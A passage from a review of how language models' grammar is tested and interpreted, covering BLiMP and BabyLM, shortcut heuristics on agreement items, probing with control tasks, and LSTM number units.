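BLiMP is also easy to run because it needs no human judges or extra training. An older collection, CoLA, contains about 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, each marked acceptable or unacceptable. To use CoLA, researchers must train a classifier, which can learn about grammar from its training examples.

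Linguists had also spent decades finding pairs of sentences that distinguish one rule from another. Many of these pairs involve rare constructions. Linzen and Baroni (2021) describe such constructions as often the most informative for linguistic theory, although success in practical applications depends mainly on common ones. The test sets let engineers use these examples without knowing the literature.

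In 2023, BLiMP became part of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, amounts closer to a child's experience. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares nine studies and competition rounds. Six used BLiMP, including all three BabyLM rounds.

Although the experiments shared a test, they were not equally informative about children. Only about 10% of the training text for the second round's winner was speech directed at children, and the third round's winner in the 10-million-word category used none. The first two rounds let models read their training text any number of times, and the third allowed ten passes. Bazin and colleagues point out that children hear each utterance only once. BLiMP scores cannot explain why one model does better than another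 when their training text, number of passes and design all differ.

BabyLM also changed the purpose of BLiMP scores. Warstadt and colleagues had designed the test to find gaps in models' grammar, but BabyLM entrants had a reason to choose designs that raised their scores.

### How does a species become standard?

Biologists have been through a similar process. The historian Robert Kohler, in *Lords of the Fly* (1994), describes how Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students turned the wild fruit fly into a laboratory tool between 1910 and 1940. They created "standard" flies by inbreeding and set up a network for exchanging stocks, which spread their methods around the world.

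Kohler (1999) calls the customs that governed access to flies and credit for discoveries a "moral economy". He argues that they arose during the early project to map the fly's genes, which produced an abundance of mutants and research problems. They lasted for most of a century. Published test sets also let one team start from another's materials. But unlike a stock of flies, which can produce mutants nobody planned, BLiMP contains only the contrasts its creators put into it.

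Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, treat model organisms as parts of a distinctive way of doing research. They call the skills, materials and social arrangements with which a group practises its science a "repertoire". *Lane-Petter's Pipeline* concludes from this that a model, whatever its scientific merit, spreads only if it fits a successful repertoire, including how scientists raise money and share results.

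Once researchers have built tools around a choice, it can be hard to switch. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* argues that researchers have an incentive to keep using organisms that suit their existing expertise and infrastructure and have a record of success. An organism's popularity may therefore reflect how well findings generalise, or just how much equipment and experience people already have.

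Staying with an established organism can be a good scientific decision. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda argue that standardised organisms are especially valuable because biologists can use them to study many phenomena, including ones they didn't first have in mind. BLiMP has some of this versatility. Researchers have used it to compare model designs, amounts of training text and theories of child learning, although all of these studies use the same 67 contrasts.

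Standardisation also makes an organism less like its wild relatives. A review of Ankeny and Leonelli's book in the BJPS Review of Books criticises them for not addressing how this affects what biologists can learn from the organism about life outside the laboratory. Sentences generated from templates raise the same concern. BLiMP's program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", although both sentences in a pair are odd in the same way.

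Shared materials also need upkeep. From the 1930s, the leading fly laboratory, at Caltech, kept nearly 600 stocks and employed a curator for them. It obtained public funding for the collection in the 1950s. SyntaxGym's developers archived its command-line software in February 2024, and the code page, cpllab's *SyntaxGym Core*, marks it as no longer supported. BLiMP is a set of sentence files, so it needs less maintenance, which may be one reason it spread further.

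### How narrow did the evidence become?

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in Transformer models, with a cut-off of July 2025. Only 42 used established benchmarks. BLiMP appeared in 29, CoLA in 11 and SyntaxGym in 3, so more than 90% of the papers did not use even the most common benchmark. This suggests that researchers can switch test sets more easily than biologists can switch species, since they can run existing models on new sentences without years of breeding.

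The papers concentrated much more heavily on one language, English, which 91% of them included and 69% studied exclusively. BERT accounted for 30% of the results. Most papers (62%) examined a single category of phenomena. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency in its review of 160 works on models' internal representations. A typical paper in that review covers either one phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, or several phenomena in very few languages, mostly English.

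Agreement remained among the most studied phenomena in Graichen and colleagues' review, along with parts of speech and sentence structure, while NPIs and filler-gap dependencies received much less attention. BLiMP's list of related work was spread evenly across agreement, NPIs and filler-gap dependencies. The two differ partly because Graichen and colleagues excluded papers mainly about LSTMs, the subject of much of the early work, and included parsing and part-of-speech studies, which were outside BLiMP's list. Of the three phenomena on that list, only agreement became a common subject in its own right in research on Transformers.

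Graichen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to convenience, since existing software makes parts of speech and agreement relatively easy to study, especially in English. The choice of English for BLiMP was also practical, because it was the native language of the linguists who wrote the templates.

BLiMP's format further limited which phenomena it could cover. The two sentences in a pair must be the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can recover, usually changes the length of a sentence, so BLiMP covers only special cases of it. Gauthier and colleagues note that many phenomena are too difficult to capture in templates and need careful work by native speakers.

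The best evidence for the value of a shared test is how hard it is to summarise papers that lack one. Graichen and colleagues originally wanted to use their whole database to work out what Transformers know about syntax, but the definitions and methods varied too much, so they turned to BLiMP for a systematic comparison. Even then, only 11 of the 25 papers whose scores they used reported separate results for each phenomenon. The others gave only an overall average, which could hide a failure on NPIs or islands.

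Researchers need a common test to compare results, but it doesn't have to be only in English. BabyLM's fourth edition has a track for models of English, Dutch and Chinese. The English-only evidence resulted from how researchers built the shared infrastructure. More of the field could have had comparable results across several languages if researchers had invested earlier in materials written by linguists who spoke other languages.

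### Two interpretability communities

The language-technology researchers who developed these tests also built a community around them. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the start of the community's focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to 2016. Many researchers struggled to find an audience until the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. The workshop immediately became one of the most popular at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. In 2020, ACL gave interpretability and analysis its own track at the main conference.

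A separate community developed around "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah coined. The term first appeared publicly in 2020, in work by OpenAI researchers on image-recognition networks. Olah wanted to distinguish reconstructing a network's internal computations from the dominant approach at the time, which highlighted the pixels that most affected an answer. In 2021, researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic turned to language models.

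Many newcomers to this community came from outside language technology, often because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. As a result, many language-technology researchers didn't know this community existed.

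Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community often reinvented existing methods and repeated old debates. Its members used probes, studied individual neurons and interpreted attention patterns, as language-technology researchers had done for years. A popular 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although other researchers had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Introductory guides often started the field's history in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss earlier warnings about probes and single neurons.

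The newer community also made its own contributions. Earlier researchers had described how individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, behave. Anthropic's researchers showed how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. The newer community also used causal interventions to confirm its interpretations of attention more often than earlier researchers had.

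Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of the tension relies partly on social-media posts by researchers who felt overlooked, so it is better evidence that methods overlapped than of how often people ignored earlier work. The two communities also had some ties. Open Philanthropy, which Saphra and Wiegreffe name as one of the funders of mechanistic interpretability, also supported SyntaxGym's lead author through a fellowship. By 2024, some language-technology researchers were calling their own work "mechanistic", and researchers from both communities spoke at the same meetings. But linguistics was still a niche interest among mechanistic researchers, so they had adopted the older community's methods more widely than its test materials.

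## How much of the success could shortcuts explain?

Early experimenters guarded against shortcuts, for instance by training networks on only nouns and by testing on meaningless sentences. Later benchmarks were larger but often easier, and several teams tried to work out how much of a good score could come from shortcuts.

### Items that simple rules can solve

BLiMP has six sets of subject-verb agreement pairs. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that in four of these sets the verb is right next to its subject. The other two have a distracting noun in between, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore solve all six sets by making the verb agree with the first noun.

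The first six items in the small test below have the same mix, and the next two are of a kind that BLiMP's agreement sets lack. The correct verb form comes first in each item.

| Item | Head of the subject (correct rule) | Nearest noun | Leftmost noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items like "The pilots laugh/laughs" | 4 right | 4 right | 4 right |
| The keys to the cabinet are/is lost | right | wrong | right |
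| The author who knows the senators laughs/laugh | right | wrong | right |
| **Score on these six** | **6** | **4** | **6** |
| The mechanic said the managers laugh/laughs | right | right | wrong |
| The mechanic said the keys to the cabinet are/is lost | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Score on all eight** | **8** | **5** | **6** |

On the first six items, the nearest-noun rule scores 67%, which could be mistaken for partial knowledge of grammar, and the leftmost-noun rule scores 100%, as does the correct rule. The last item is the only one that both shortcuts get wrong. Other shortcuts do even better. For example, "Agree with the first noun after the most recent verb, or with the first noun if there is no earlier verb" gets seven of the eight items right and fails only on the one about the author who knows the senators.

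To measure the problem across whole benchmarks, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on transcripts of speech to children, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same material. They used two benchmarks, BLiMP and Zorro, which is similar to BLiMP but uses only words BabyBERTa knows. They also wrote a simple rule by hand for each set of pairs.

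| | Zorro (23 sets) | BLiMP (67 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa, average accuracy | 78.9% | 60.7% |
| 5-gram model of words | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| 5-gram model of parts of speech | 57.6% | 37.9% |
| Sets on which either 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa | 11 | 23 |
| Hand-written rules, average accuracy | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| Sets that a hand-written rule solved perfectly | 14 | 14 |

The paper's text gives 21 BLiMP sets instead of 23, but its set-by-set scores contain at least 22 such cases, so 23 is probably right. The text also gives the 5-gram model's Zorro score as 78.91%, but the tables show that this is BabyBERTa's score. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues use the figure to argue that Zorro is much easier than BLiMP, where a 5-gram model trained on newspaper text scored 60.5%. The correct figure is 63.4%, so that comparison shows little difference, although the results from the hand-written rules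 still suggest that Zorro is easier.

Beating BabyBERTa on a third of BLiMP is only weak evidence against the benchmark, because the word-based 5-gram model did no better than guessing overall and some of its wins came on sets where BabyBERTa did very poorly. On one NPI set, for example, the 5-gram model scored 56.4% and BabyBERTa 20.3%. Other results are stronger evidence against the benchmark. On the NPI set that tests whether "not" is present, the 5-gram model scored 100% and BabyBERTa 73.8%. On one type of island, the part-of-speech model scored 93.4% and BabyBERTa 47.1%.

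Neither 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on any agreement set in either benchmark. But on the two BLiMP agreement sets with distractors, BabyBERTa scored 29.0% and 35.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It can't have been using the leftmost-noun rule, which would have scored 100%. The criticism of these sets therefore limits what a high score would prove, but doesn't explain how BabyBERTa chose its answers.

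The results from the hand-written rules also need careful interpretation. In Zorro's set on adjunct islands, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gets every item right, so the items don't require grammar. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tailored each rule to its set, and they don't claim that models use such rules. A language model trained on ordinary text has no reason to pay special attention to the third-last word. On BLiMP's six agreement sets, the hand-written rules scored only about 50% to 73%, because they relied on cues such as the number of words ending in "s" and never looked for the leftmost noun. The claim about the leftmost noun comes from reading the sentences, not from this experiment.

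### A success that depended on two words

Linguists had already encountered this problem with much simpler models. In 2005, Reali and Christiansen reported that a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it, could recognise complex questions after training on speech to one-year-olds. It chose the correct version in 96 of 100 pairs like "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?" Its training text contained no questions of this type, and linguists often cited such questions as something children know without having heard examples.

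Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87%, and traced where the success came from. One of their pairs was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" The sentences differ in only three pairs of adjacent words each, so the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(\text{is}\mid\text{who})\;P(\text{crying}\mid\text{is})\;P(\text{hurt}\mid\text{crying})}{P(\text{crying}\mid\text{who})\;P(\text{is}\mid\text{crying})\;P(\text{hurt}\mid\text{is})}=\frac{134.84\times 0.04\times 0.03}{0.04\times 7.18\times 0.03}\approx 18.8$$

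with each probability in units of 1 in 100,000. Only "who is" had occurred in the training text. For the other five, the model fell back on how common the second word was, so the values for "crying" and "hurt" cancel. "Who is" alone makes the correct sentence almost 19 times as probable.

Every correct sentence in the test contained "who is" or "that is", and Kam and colleagues attribute 80 of the 87 successes to these two word pairs. In the training text, neither pair occurred in a relative clause. "Who is" came from questions such as "Who is in there?" and "that is" from statements such as "That is a rose." When Kam and colleagues relabelled "who" and "that" in relative clauses as separate words, accuracy fell to 18%, with ties in another 46% of sentence pairs. In other tests, accuracy was 35% for questions like "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?", 49% for questions with "does" and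 32.5% for Dutch questions.

Varying the construction was enough to expose this shortcut. Such questions remain difficult for small models. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on fewer than 100 million words barely exceed chance on question formation.

### Duplicates and a capital letter

Even the formatting of a test can change its result. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) tested Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM on Marvin and Linzen's (2018) agreement templates. Some of the test sentences differed only after the verb. Because the model's prediction depends only on the words before the verb, these sentences repeated the same test item, and Hao removed the duplicates. The sentences were also entirely in lower case, although the model treats "The" and "the" as different words, so Hao tested it with and without a capital letter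 at the start.

| Example | Is the subject the first noun? | Lower case | Capitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | Yes | 65% | 84% |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | Yes | 68% | 87% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | Yes | 59% | 69% |
| The manager that the skater admires | No | 90% | 90% |
| The mechanic said the manager laughs | No | 100% | 96% |

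Accuracy rose only where the subject was the first noun. Hao suggests that because "The" almost always begins a sentence, it is a cue to which noun is likely to be the subject. If so, correcting the format also gave the model a cue favouring the first noun, which would explain the small drop in the bottom row.

Formatting may also explain some disagreements between papers. Three earlier papers tested LSTMs of the same design on sentences like the one about the surgeon and reported scores of 57%, 68% and 89%.

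The right-hand column is also evidence against simple shortcuts. When the two nouns differ in number, the nearest-noun rule fails on the top three constructions and the leftmost-noun rule fails on the bottom two. The model did fairly well on both groups, so neither rule can explain its answers. Hao also estimated how much each word contributed to the model's choice. When the model was right, the subject usually contributed more than the other noun, and accuracy tended to be higher on constructions where the subject was more often the largest contributor (a correlation of 0.65). But the subject was the largest contributor in only 32% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase, and "the" often contributed as much as the nouns. The model distinguished subjects from other nouns to some extent, but less cleanly than a grammatical rule would.

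### Which verbs should count?

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, showed that an agreement score also depends on which verbs the researchers include. In their simplest example, "be" and "exist" are the only verbs that can follow "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose a model assigns these probabilities (the numbers are invented, but they produce the scores in the original example):

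| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

A test that includes only "be" gives the model 100%. A test that counts both verbs equally gives it 50%, because it prefers "exists" to "exist". If the model writes the next word itself, it will choose a correct form 70% of the time. For a context *c* and a set of verbs *L*, with ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ as the correct and wrong forms of each verb, the equally weighted (EW) and model-weighted (MW) scores are

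$$\text{EW}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\mathbf{1}\left[P(\ell_+\mid c)>P(\ell_-\mid c)\right]\qquad \text{MW}=\frac{\sum_{\ell\in L}P(\ell_+\mid c)}{\sum_{\ell\in L}\left[P(\ell_+\mid c)+P(\ell_-\mid c)\right]}$$

EW measures whether a model can inflect any verb, while MW measures how often the verbs it would produce are correct. Newman and colleagues calculated both with about 1,000 verbs per model.

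| Model and test | Original verbs | EW | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentences like "The mechanic said the manager laughs" | 89% | 67% | 92% |
| BERT, BLiMP agreement | 90% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-2, across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-2, BLiMP agreement | 91% | 75% | 82% |

Some of GPT-2's apparent errors may not be errors. After "The officer", the word "experience" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". This ambiguity doesn't arise when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, so it can't explain why GPT-2 does worse on those sentences.

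An unlucky choice of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. The original test filled the blank in "The senators that the skater \_\_ are young" with forms of "like", "hate" and "love". BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes" and scored 67%, but it correctly inflected the verbs it gave the highest probability there, such as "meets" and "sees". These results are fairly good evidence that BERT writes grammatical text, but they don't show that it has a rule for all verbs, because its scores fell by up to 40% on verbs to which it gave very low probability.

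### Common and rare verb forms

A verb may be unlikely because it is rare or because it doesn't fit the sentence. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of frequency by training BERT from scratch, which let them count and control how often each verb form appeared in the training data. They tested the model on about 7.5 million nonsense sentences, made by combining 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames.

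BERT's average error rate on these was 16.8%, but the rate varied widely with how common each form was in the training text. It was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5%, which is worse than guessing, when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat", for example, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

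Verbs that appear much more often in one form than the other could be difficult for some other reason, so Wei and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back a set number of examples of each form, and trained new models. The models made more errors as the number of examples of the wrong form increased and the number for the correct form stayed the same, so frequency was a cause of the errors. BERT also needed 10 to 100 examples of a verb form to learn whether it was singular or plural, although one clear example could in principle be enough.

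The same study contains some of the best evidence that BERT had learned more than word combinations. A model that had only memorised which subjects occur with which verbs would have to guess on new combinations and get half of them wrong. BERT's error rate on subject-verb pairs it had not seen in training was 17.6% in nonsense sentences and 8.8% in natural ones, compared with 15.6% and 3.3% on pairs it had seen. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT generally applies the agreement rule but struggles to overcome a strong preference for the more common form. They could not determine whether, where the two forms differed most in frequency, BERT had the rule and overrode it or had no rule at all. Research on such effects continues, and *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) tests whether models that can retrieve stored text are less affected by rare words.

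### Agreement in languages that nobody speaks

Suppose a network passes every control and really has learned English agreement. It doesn't follow that it learned in the way people do. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained LSTMs of the Gulordava design on English Wikipedia text that they had altered in ways no human language works. In each version, they inserted a marker at a random point in the sentence and changed what followed:

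- **Reversed:** the remaining words came in reverse order, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks".
- **Repeated:** a random word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed. In the test, this word was the wrong form of the verb, so the network had to count the repetitions to know when the right one was due.
- **Shuffled:** a different word from the vocabulary replaced each remaining word, always the same one for a given word.

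Agreement accuracy was 79.3% on both ordinary English and the reversed version, 73.2% on the repeated one and 75.6% on the shuffled one. None of the differences was statistically significant. But there were only a few training runs per version, and the standard error for the repeated version was 4.6 points, so a real drop of six points could have gone undetected. The result for reversed sentences is the most striking, because the reversal leaves words that belong together far apart and mixed in with other words.

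Mitchell and Bowers conclude that these networks have no built-in preference for the structures found in human languages. The evidence they cite about humans is less clear. In one study, neither a man with an exceptional gift for languages nor ordinary adults learned a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence. In another, German speakers learned to place a negation marker after the third word, but they responded more slowly than with natural rules.

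This experiment weakens the argument that a network must resemble a human learner because it has mastered agreement, which matters most to researchers who use language models to study how children learn. The experiment doesn't show that the networks used shortcuts in English, because a very flexible learner could acquire the correct rule from English text and still learn a strange rule from strange text.

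### What has held up, and what researchers have changed

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues themselves say that simple methods fail on many sets. On BLiMP's two agreement sets with distractors, the 5-gram model trained on newspaper text scored far below chance, so the neural models that did well there must have learned some long-distance pattern, even if it was only the leftmost-noun rule. A later result also suggests that these sets measure something the adjacent ones do not. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified a few components they had identified with filler-gap sentences, all the improvement in agreement came from sentences with distractors.

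Instead of templates, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a collection of 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight plausible, hand-written examples of each and graded human ratings. It covers far more constructions than BLiMP, but even here a trigram model, which uses only the two previous words, did about as well as BabyBERTa when the scoring adjusted for word frequency.

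Sentences written by linguists can also be badly matched. Hu and colleagues' 2025 theory requires both sentences in a pair to express nearly the same message, but they found one pair from the same journal that set a sentence about bruised apples against "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". They discarded the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. Kumon and Yanaka apply a narrower control, using only BLiMP pairs with equal token counts, because a difference in length can skew the probabilities.

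Easy test items still affect conclusions drawn from BLiMP. Graichen and colleagues suspect that models' high scores on ellipsis come from the dataset rather than the phenomenon. A hand-written rule supports this suspicion: choosing the sentence whose last word also appears earlier in it gets at least 99% of one ellipsis set right. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BabyLM model scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words. A GPT-2 model trained on the same amount scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of constructions from the debate about innate grammar. The models differ, so the 16-point gap isn't due to the tests alone.

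*Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) uses a different form of test, in which a model sees seven sentences that follow a pattern and must choose the eighth. The wrong answers contain different mistakes, such as the wrong verb form or the wrong number of intervening phrases, so researchers can see which kind of error a model makes. But the subject is the first noun in every sentence of the agreement puzzle, so the leftmost-noun rule would still give the right verb.

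A more direct approach is to train a model on examples that fit two rules, then test it on sentences where the rules disagree. The Mixed Signals Generalization Set does this with a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". According to Bazin and colleagues, most entries in the first BabyLM competition followed the surface rule, including the winner in the 10-million-word category. The winner in the 100-million-word category weakly favored the grammatical rule.

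*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ordinary training text. Sentences with attractors are a learner's direct evidence that English agreement follows structure and not word order. To control for this, the study removes every sentence in which a noun phrase comes between a subject and its verb, even if that noun phrase has the same number as the subject. If a model trained on the remaining text still makes verbs agree with the head of the subject, it can't have learned to do so from direct examples.

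## What was found inside the models, and how far can those findings be trusted?

A test score shows how often a model prefers the right verb, but not how it arrives at that preference. To find out, researchers examined activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence. Agreement suited this work well because the verb's form depends on one piece of information, whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers could therefore look for that information at every word between the subject and the verb.

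### Reading number from activations

Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes on the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had published. They worked in four steps:

1. Run the network on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, and record its activations at each word.
2. Label every recording "singular" or "plural", according to the main verb.
3. Train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations.
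4. Test the probe on new sentences.

Probe accuracy in the memory cell of the network's second layer averaged 91% on sentences where the network went on to give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65% on sentences where it did the reverse.

They then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject worked poorly a few words later, while probes trained on the words in between worked at each other's positions. The network therefore represents number in at least two ways, one around the subject and a more stable one afterwards. In sentences that the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor appeared, which suggested that the network had stored the number badly from the start.

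To test this, they stopped the network just after the subject, let the probe predict the verb's number, and shifted the activations *h* slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error *L*:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce versions. The gain on the nonce versions is better evidence because it amounts to 18 of 369 sentences, while the gain on the originals amounts to only three sentences. The results show that changing what the probe reads can change the verb the network prefers. The method is not a way to repair a model, because the researchers had to supply the correct answer to compute the error.

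### Why a good probe is not enough

Without an intervention like this, a probe's accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task by itself or may read information that the model never uses.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random label from the same 45 and used it wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

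| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

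Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but criticise this control task. It always gives "love" the same label, although in real text the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A learner that only memorised words would be ideal here, so the control measures a probe's capacity to memorise words and may miss other ways it could learn the task.

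Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. Researchers also adapt them to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes of activations from models that write out their reasoning. Such a probe could succeed just by detecting how far along the reasoning is, so one control assigns random labels to positions instead of words. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

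A selective probe can still read information that the model ignores. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested for this in BERT by erasing what the probe had found. Suppose a linear probe reads number along a direction θ. They removed that direction from each activation *r*:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^{\top} r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}}\,\theta$$

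If θ is (1, 0) and *r* is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2), and the probe can no longer detect the number. They trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the number. Then they ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations. If BERT had been using the erased information, it should now choose the wrong verb more often.

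Erasing information about number from BERT reduced its accuracy, but the effect depended on where the information was erased and which probe was used to find it. Erasing number at the subject reduced accuracy in layers up to the eighth, while erasing it at the verb's position did so only after the ninth. By then, the information had evidently moved from the subject to the verb's position. BERT also used different directions to represent number in nouns and verbs, so erasing the verb direction at the subject did not reduce accuracy. A probe trained on both nouns and verbs identified number almost perfectly, but erasing the information it found had little effect at the verb's position. A researcher who saw only that probe's score could have wrongly concluded that BERT has a single, general representation of number.

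Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention, which moves information between words. Accuracy fell by about 10% when they blocked only the direct path from the subject to the verb, but by up to 40% when they stopped every word from attending to the subject. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words.

### Two units that carry number

Erasing a direction affects many units at once. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined individual units in the same LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and retested agreement. Accuracy on the harder sentences consistently fell to around chance only when unit 776 or unit 988 was set to zero. In the table, a dash means a drop of less than 10%.

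| Sentences | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Wikipedia sentences from 2016 | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. The researchers found unit 988 by using controlled sentences. They would have missed it with only the Wikipedia sentences, because those mix easy and hard cases.

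Lakretz and colleagues could also explain how the units keep the number. An LSTM updates each memory value *C* at word *t* as follows:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is a new candidate value, and the gates *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1. The unit replaces its old value with the candidate when *f* = 0 and *i* = 1, and keeps its old value, whatever the current word is, when *f* = 1 and *i* = 0. If a unit stores the subject's number at the subject and then keeps it until the verb, it will carry that number past any attractor. The two number units closely followed this pattern.

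To find what sets the gates at the right time, the researchers looked for units whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each word, a measure of sentence structure that doesn't involve number. One of these, unit 1150, was active from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply afterwards. Its connections to both number units were unusually strong and had the right signs to keep the old value and block new ones.

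The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than the evidence for the number units. Switching off the whole group of structure-tracking units reduced accuracy on most sentences with an intervening noun, but the case for unit 1150 rests on its activity and connections. Still, only copying the first noun's number would not require a unit that follows the subject-verb link through different constructions. The main results also appeared in networks with other random starting values and settings, so they were not specific to one training run.

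This account seems to conflict with the earlier probing result. Giulianelli and colleagues found that when the network was about to make a mistake, it had already stored number poorly at the subject. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two number units almost always held the right value, even in those cases. But the probes read whole layers, which also contain units that encode only the most recent noun's number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these units and suggested they interfere with the correct signal. These units could explain part of the disagreement, although the two teams also used different sentences.

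### Near and distant subjects

For easy sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", the short-range units were enough, and no single unit mattered. The network thus used different mechanisms for nearby and distant subjects. It was an open question whether Transformers share this division, since they have no memory cell and can retrieve information directly from earlier words.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) studies subject-verb agreement using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through one component. Let *y* be the probability of the verb form that is wrong for the original subject, divided by the probability of the correct form. Suppose that after "The author" a model gives "laughs" a probability of 0.10 and "laugh" 0.01, so *y* is 0.1. If changing the subject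 to "The authors" reverses these probabilities, the ratio of "laugh" to "laughs" becomes 10. The total effect of changing the subject is the relative change in this ratio, 10/0.1 − 1 = 99.

To measure the indirect effect of a neuron *z*, they kept the original sentence but gave that neuron the value it would have had after "The authors". Averaged over beginnings of sentences *u* and verbs *v*, the indirect effect is

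$$\text{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[\frac{y_{\,z \leftarrow z(\text{swapped subject})}(u,v)}{y(u,v)} - 1\right]$$

If this raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.15, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.5. A neuron that plays no part in agreement has an effect of zero.

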